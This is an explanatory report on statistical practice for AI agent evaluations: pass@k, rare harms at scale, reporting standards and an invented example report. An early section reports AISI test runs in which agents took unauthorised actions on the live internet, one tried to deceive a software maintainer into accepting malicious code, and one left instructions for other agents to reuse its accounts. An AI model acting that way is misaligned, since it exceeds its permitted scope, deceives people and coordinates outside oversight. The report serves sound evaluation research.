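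Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. Even rare harms can then occur without an attacker retrying, because ordinary users run the agent so many times. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one run in a million, and its users make ten million runs a day. On average, ten runs a day would be harmful. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 99.9% chance of containing no harmful runs, and an evaluator would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

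Pass@k is of little use here, even with k set to the number of daily runs. With ten million runs a day, at least one harmful run is almost certain whether the rate is one in a million or one in a thousand, even though the higher rate means about 10,000 harmful runs a day rather than about ten. The expected number of incidents and their severity are more informative. A harmful run can also do damage without anyone recognising it, so the limits that imperfect checking places on an attacker do not apply.

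AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs from July 2026, in which AISI gave agents based on seven models a security challenge on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

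The overall rate of 8% hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to 28%.

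The 21% for Mythos 5 is also less precise than a rate from 43 independent runs would be. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine affected runs were therefore not independent, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in total but traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The same events can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of connected incidents.

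The testing conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not specifically told them to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions, but it says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Multiplying 8% by the number of runs in public use would be a serious mistake. The incident does establish that such behaviour can occur without anyone requesting it, and one confirmed case would have been enough to establish that.

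Simulations let evaluators estimate how often an agent behaves this way without putting outsiders at risk. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An average rate is the right measure for that comparison because it is about how often the agent misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave.

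A test in which nothing goes wrong has the same weakness as a capability test in which every run fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. A million uneventful runs of office work would reveal little about how an agent behaves when it faces a security challenge it cannot solve.

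After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during security evaluations, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleadingly low rate for security testing, because all four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

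The search is less reassuring the more incidents Claude would have missed. Claude found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, even if the unknown incidents were no harder to spot than the known ones.

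## What an evaluation report should state

A reader can allow for a small number of attempts, a tight token limit or a lenient grader only if the evaluator reports them, and evaluators often don't. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed research on getting language models to comply with harmful requests. They found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out how the rate was calculated. Other researchers usually cannot correct an unfair comparison unless the original team logged its data in detail.

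### Eight items and the errors they prevent

| What to state | What a reader might otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|
| Number of runs per task (n) | Comparing the best of ten runs with the best of five |
| Number of successes on each task | Assuming that an average of 10% means a 10% chance on every task |
| Rule for stopping | Reading a success on the fifth and last run as one success in five planned runs |
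| k, and the attacker it represents | Applying pass@25 to a target that locks after three attempts |
| When the evaluator chose k | Trusting a threshold result that depends on a k chosen afterwards |
| Budget per run | Taking failure under a tight limit for inability |
| Failed, refused and discarded runs | Mistaking the success rate of completed runs for that of all runs |
| Error rates of the grader | Counting false successes as a capability |

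The number of successes on each task is the most useful item to report, because it lets readers calculate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to n. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 vulnerabilities in web applications and on eight simulated company networks, running each test three times. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web vulnerabilities at least once and 17 of them in two or more runs. Its average success rate was 16.1%, or 53 successes in 330 chances. These figures imply that it found 5 vulnerabilities in all three runs, 12 in two and 14 in one, so pass@2 is 24% and pass^3 is 5%. Readers could not calculate either from the average and the best of three alone.

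If the number of runs depended on the results, the evaluator should give the rule for when to stop and the number of runs on each task. Singh and Singh point out that a table of success counts for one fixed number of runs does not describe such data.

A report should give a reason for its value of k, such as "k = 5, because the login page locks after five failures". Chouldechova and colleagues recommend describing the threat more fully, including what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to have, and what resources and information they can use. An evaluator with no particular attacker in mind can report the whole curve instead of choosing one k.

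Registering the plan in advance shows that the evaluator did not pick k to suit the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as best practice. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft the report of results before they start setting up the model for testing. A draft results table with k filled in and the scores left blank would show that the evaluator chose k before seeing any scores.

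A report should give the budget in tokens as well as money, since prices change. It also helps to say whether a larger budget would have made a difference. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of two open models on security tasks, in which members of the same network allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no further successes. Mythos Preview's failures at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens are less conclusive, because its performance was still improving at that limit.

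Runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. In the joint exercise, the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the faults may have lowered the success rates. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 trials on the simulated networks in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue for safety reasons. Excluding refusals is reasonable when estimating what the model could do for someone who got past them, but counting them as failures is better for estimating what an ordinary user would get from the released model. An evaluator can give both rates, along with the number of refusals.

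A report should state what share of real successes the grader passes and what share of failures it passes. If these are 90% and 5%, a measured success rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 18%. In another part of the joint exercise, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. These figures can't be used for the same correction because they combine errors in both directions. UK AISI adds that in most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, so relying on them would have made the agents look safer than they were. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

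### Charts and labels

A line chart with k on the horizontal axis can show most of the results. One curve shows pass@k for every k from 1 to n, with a confidence interval at each point, and a second can show pass^k. A second horizontal axis can give the cost of k attempts, as long as it is labeled as the most an attacker would spend, since an attacker who stops at the first success will often spend less. On a task with p = 0.5, an attacker willing to make five attempts makes only 1.9 on average.

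A chart should show the observed best as a separate mark, labelled with the number of runs it was chosen from. This matters especially for graded scores. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested a research assistant made by NVIDIA in 22 attack scenarios. They ran each scenario's 21 attacks five times and scored the risk from 0 to 1. The maximum for a scenario at one stage of the agent's work is therefore the highest of 105 scores, and its label should give that number.

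Ghosh and colleagues also scored every run at three stages of the agent's work, which gave 6,930 measurements from 2,310 runs. Scores from the same run are related, so an evaluator who reports a large number of measurements should state how many separate runs and scenarios they came from.

A report should also state what any shaded band on a plot represents. Liu and colleagues, for example, plot the average of three runs and shade the area between the best and the worst. With three runs, such a band contains the agent's true median score only about 75% of the time. It also tends to widen as the evaluator adds runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

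The names of measures can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for the average success rate of three single runs, which estimates pass@1, and "Pass@3 (Max)" for pass@3 in the usual sense. They also report a "Pass@1" from a single attempt, and on the simulated networks its ranking differs from that of the three-run average. Qwen-3.7-Max is second on the single attempt with 19.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 is joint fourth with 12.2%. On the average, Claude Opus 4.7 is second with 15.0% and Qwen-3.7-Max is third with 13.0%. The average is the better guide because it uses more data, although counting the 12 refusals as failures could move Claude Opus 4.7 out of second place.

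A report should visibly distinguish the measured part of a curve from any forecast for more attempts than the evaluator ran, for instance by drawing the forecast as a dashed line labeled with the name of the model used. Singh and Singh propose that evaluators report direct estimates, for k up to n, separately from both the range of values compatible with the data for larger k and any forecast that depends on a particular model. They also ask evaluators to report how well the model predicted results that were not used to fit it.

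### An invented report

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 40 security tasks, running each one ten times. The evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and chose k = 5 because the targets of interest lock an account after five failures. Each run could use up to 5 million tokens and cost $6 on average. A server fault stopped 12 runs before the agent did anything, and the evaluator replaced them.

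The grader passed 79 of the 400 runs. The evaluator read all 79 transcripts and found that the agent had copied a published solution in five, so these count as failures. The evaluator also read 50 of the runs that the grader had rejected and found that none had succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the share of rejections that were wrong is about 6%. The table shows the corrected results.

| Successes in ten runs | Number of tasks |
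|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 |

The next table is calculated from these counts. Its intervals are approximate because they are calculated using the normal (bell-curve) approximation, with the 40 tasks treated as a sample of similar tasks. A full report would give results for all ten values of k.

| k | Maximum cost per task | pass@k | 95% interval for pass@k | pass^k |
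|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | 18.5% | 9% to 28% | 18.5% |
| 3 | $18 | 29% | 17% to 41% | 10% |
| 5 | $30 | 35% | 22% to 48% | 9% |
| 10 | $60 | 45% | 29% to 61% | 7.5% |

A poor summary of this evaluation would be:

> The agent solved 55% of the tasks.

The 55% is the share of tasks with at least one run that the grader passed. It includes four tasks on which the only apparent successes were copied solutions. Those five false successes raise the average success rate by just over one percentage point, from 18.5% to 19.75%, but they raise the best of ten by ten points. The summary also gives no hint that the agent had ten runs at every task. A better version would be:

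> The agent succeeded in 18.5% of runs (95% interval 9% to 28%), and each run cost $6 on average. With five attempts per task, the limit for the targets we considered, it would solve about 35% of such tasks (22% to 48%). It solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten runs, excluding copied solutions.

If readers want to know about 100 attempts, the evaluator could add that a Beta-Binomial model fitted to the counts forecasts 61%. Without the model, the share of unsolved tasks only limits the figure to between 45% and 99.7%, or between 29% and nearly 100% after allowing for sampling error. Reporting these ranges with the forecast would show readers how much it depends on the model.

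The wording of a claim about a single task should depend on the result. For any of the six tasks that the agent completed only once, the evaluator can write: "The agent can complete this task. It did so in one of ten runs, and we confirmed the success from the transcript."

A claim about how often the agent succeeds should include the uncertainty interval and the test conditions, for example, "The agent succeeded in one of ten runs (10%, 95% interval 2% to 40%) with a limit of 5 million tokens." Saying that the agent "rarely" succeeds would be premature, because the interval extends to 40%.

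If an agent fails every run of a task, the evaluator can write, "The agent did not complete this task in ten runs. This result is compatible with a success probability of up to 26% per run under the same conditions." Writing that the agent "cannot" complete the task would overstate the result.

### Published advice and official guidance

After 60,000 runs, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators estimate pass@1 from several runs per task, calculate in advance how many runs they need to detect the difference they care about, and consider reporting pass@k and pass^k as well. This is good advice for comparing coding agents, the subject of their study. However, they call pass@k an "optimistic bound" on performance, which could mislead a reader worried about attacks, because pass@5 is not an upper limit for an attacker with 50 attempts. A risk assessment therefore also needs to link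 k to a particular attacker, as Chouldechova and colleagues ask.

The joint testing exercise put much of this advice into practice. Its security tests used ten runs per task, and the participants published the temperature and token limit. They analysed the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model and acknowledged that the exercise had limited statistical power and covered few models.

Official guidance supports repeated runs and intervals but leaves the specific numbers to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run each item several times, document how many times, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It notes that the choice between pass@k and an average changes what the evaluation measures, and asks evaluators to state which they used. It also suggests that worst-case statistics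 may suit risk assessment better than average accuracy. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of models. It excludes agent evaluations and safeguard tests from its scope but says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and its practices are voluntary. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 and explained in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the responses, pointed to research on the reliability of agents, which pass^k captures but pass@k does not.

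A separate NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), deals with uncertainty more directly. It states that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. It proposes generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each task is and how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression. Evaluators who use this method still need to publish success counts so that other researchers can check its assumptions.

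The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold under real-world conditions, which is a reason to match k and the budget to a realistic attacker. An evaluator can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without showing how much results vary between runs, though the requirement does not imply any particular number of runs.

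### Cost and confidentiality

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) write in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that few benchmark studies try to quantify uncertainty, partly because repeated experiments take time and money. To detect a 2-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs of each of 500 tasks. Their own runs used about 426,000 tokens each on average, so this would take about 1.9 billion tokens per agent. They acknowledge the burden on academic groups like their own, but argue that decisions based on unreliable results cost more in the long run.

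This objection applies more to making new runs than to reporting existing ones. Most of the eight items take almost no work to publish, because the evaluator already has them. The main exception is the grader's error rate, which takes people's time to measure, though reading a sample of transcripts may be enough. An evaluator with little money can also make a more modest claim. According to Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, two passes per agent are usually enough to detect a 5-point difference. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with limited resources should put first. The number of runs and the success counts are good candidates, because they are easy to publish and readers can calculate a lot from them.

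Confidentiality is a more serious concern for some details. A list of named targets with the agent's success rate on each could show an attacker where to begin, and a published attack might work on unpatched systems. Publishing the tasks can also spoil a benchmark, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

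Evaluators can report success counts without naming tasks or describing attacks. The table of counts in the invented report does neither, yet readers can use it to calculate pass@k for every k up to ten. The table does not show whether two agents succeeded on the same tasks, which readers need to know to compare the agents precisely. Evaluators can show this by giving each task a code number and using the same numbers for every agent. If the model's identity is also sensitive, they can withhold it, as the participants in the joint exercise did.

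Some researchers publish much more. Ghosh and colleagues released records of over 10,000 runs, covering attacks and defences, to help others study agent safety. Liu and colleagues published their whole benchmark, including its vulnerable applications and networks. Publishing this material lets others check the grading and repeat the tests, but future models may learn from it. An evaluator who keeps the tasks and transcripts private can still let an independent reviewer inspect them in confidence and publish the reviewer's count of false successes.
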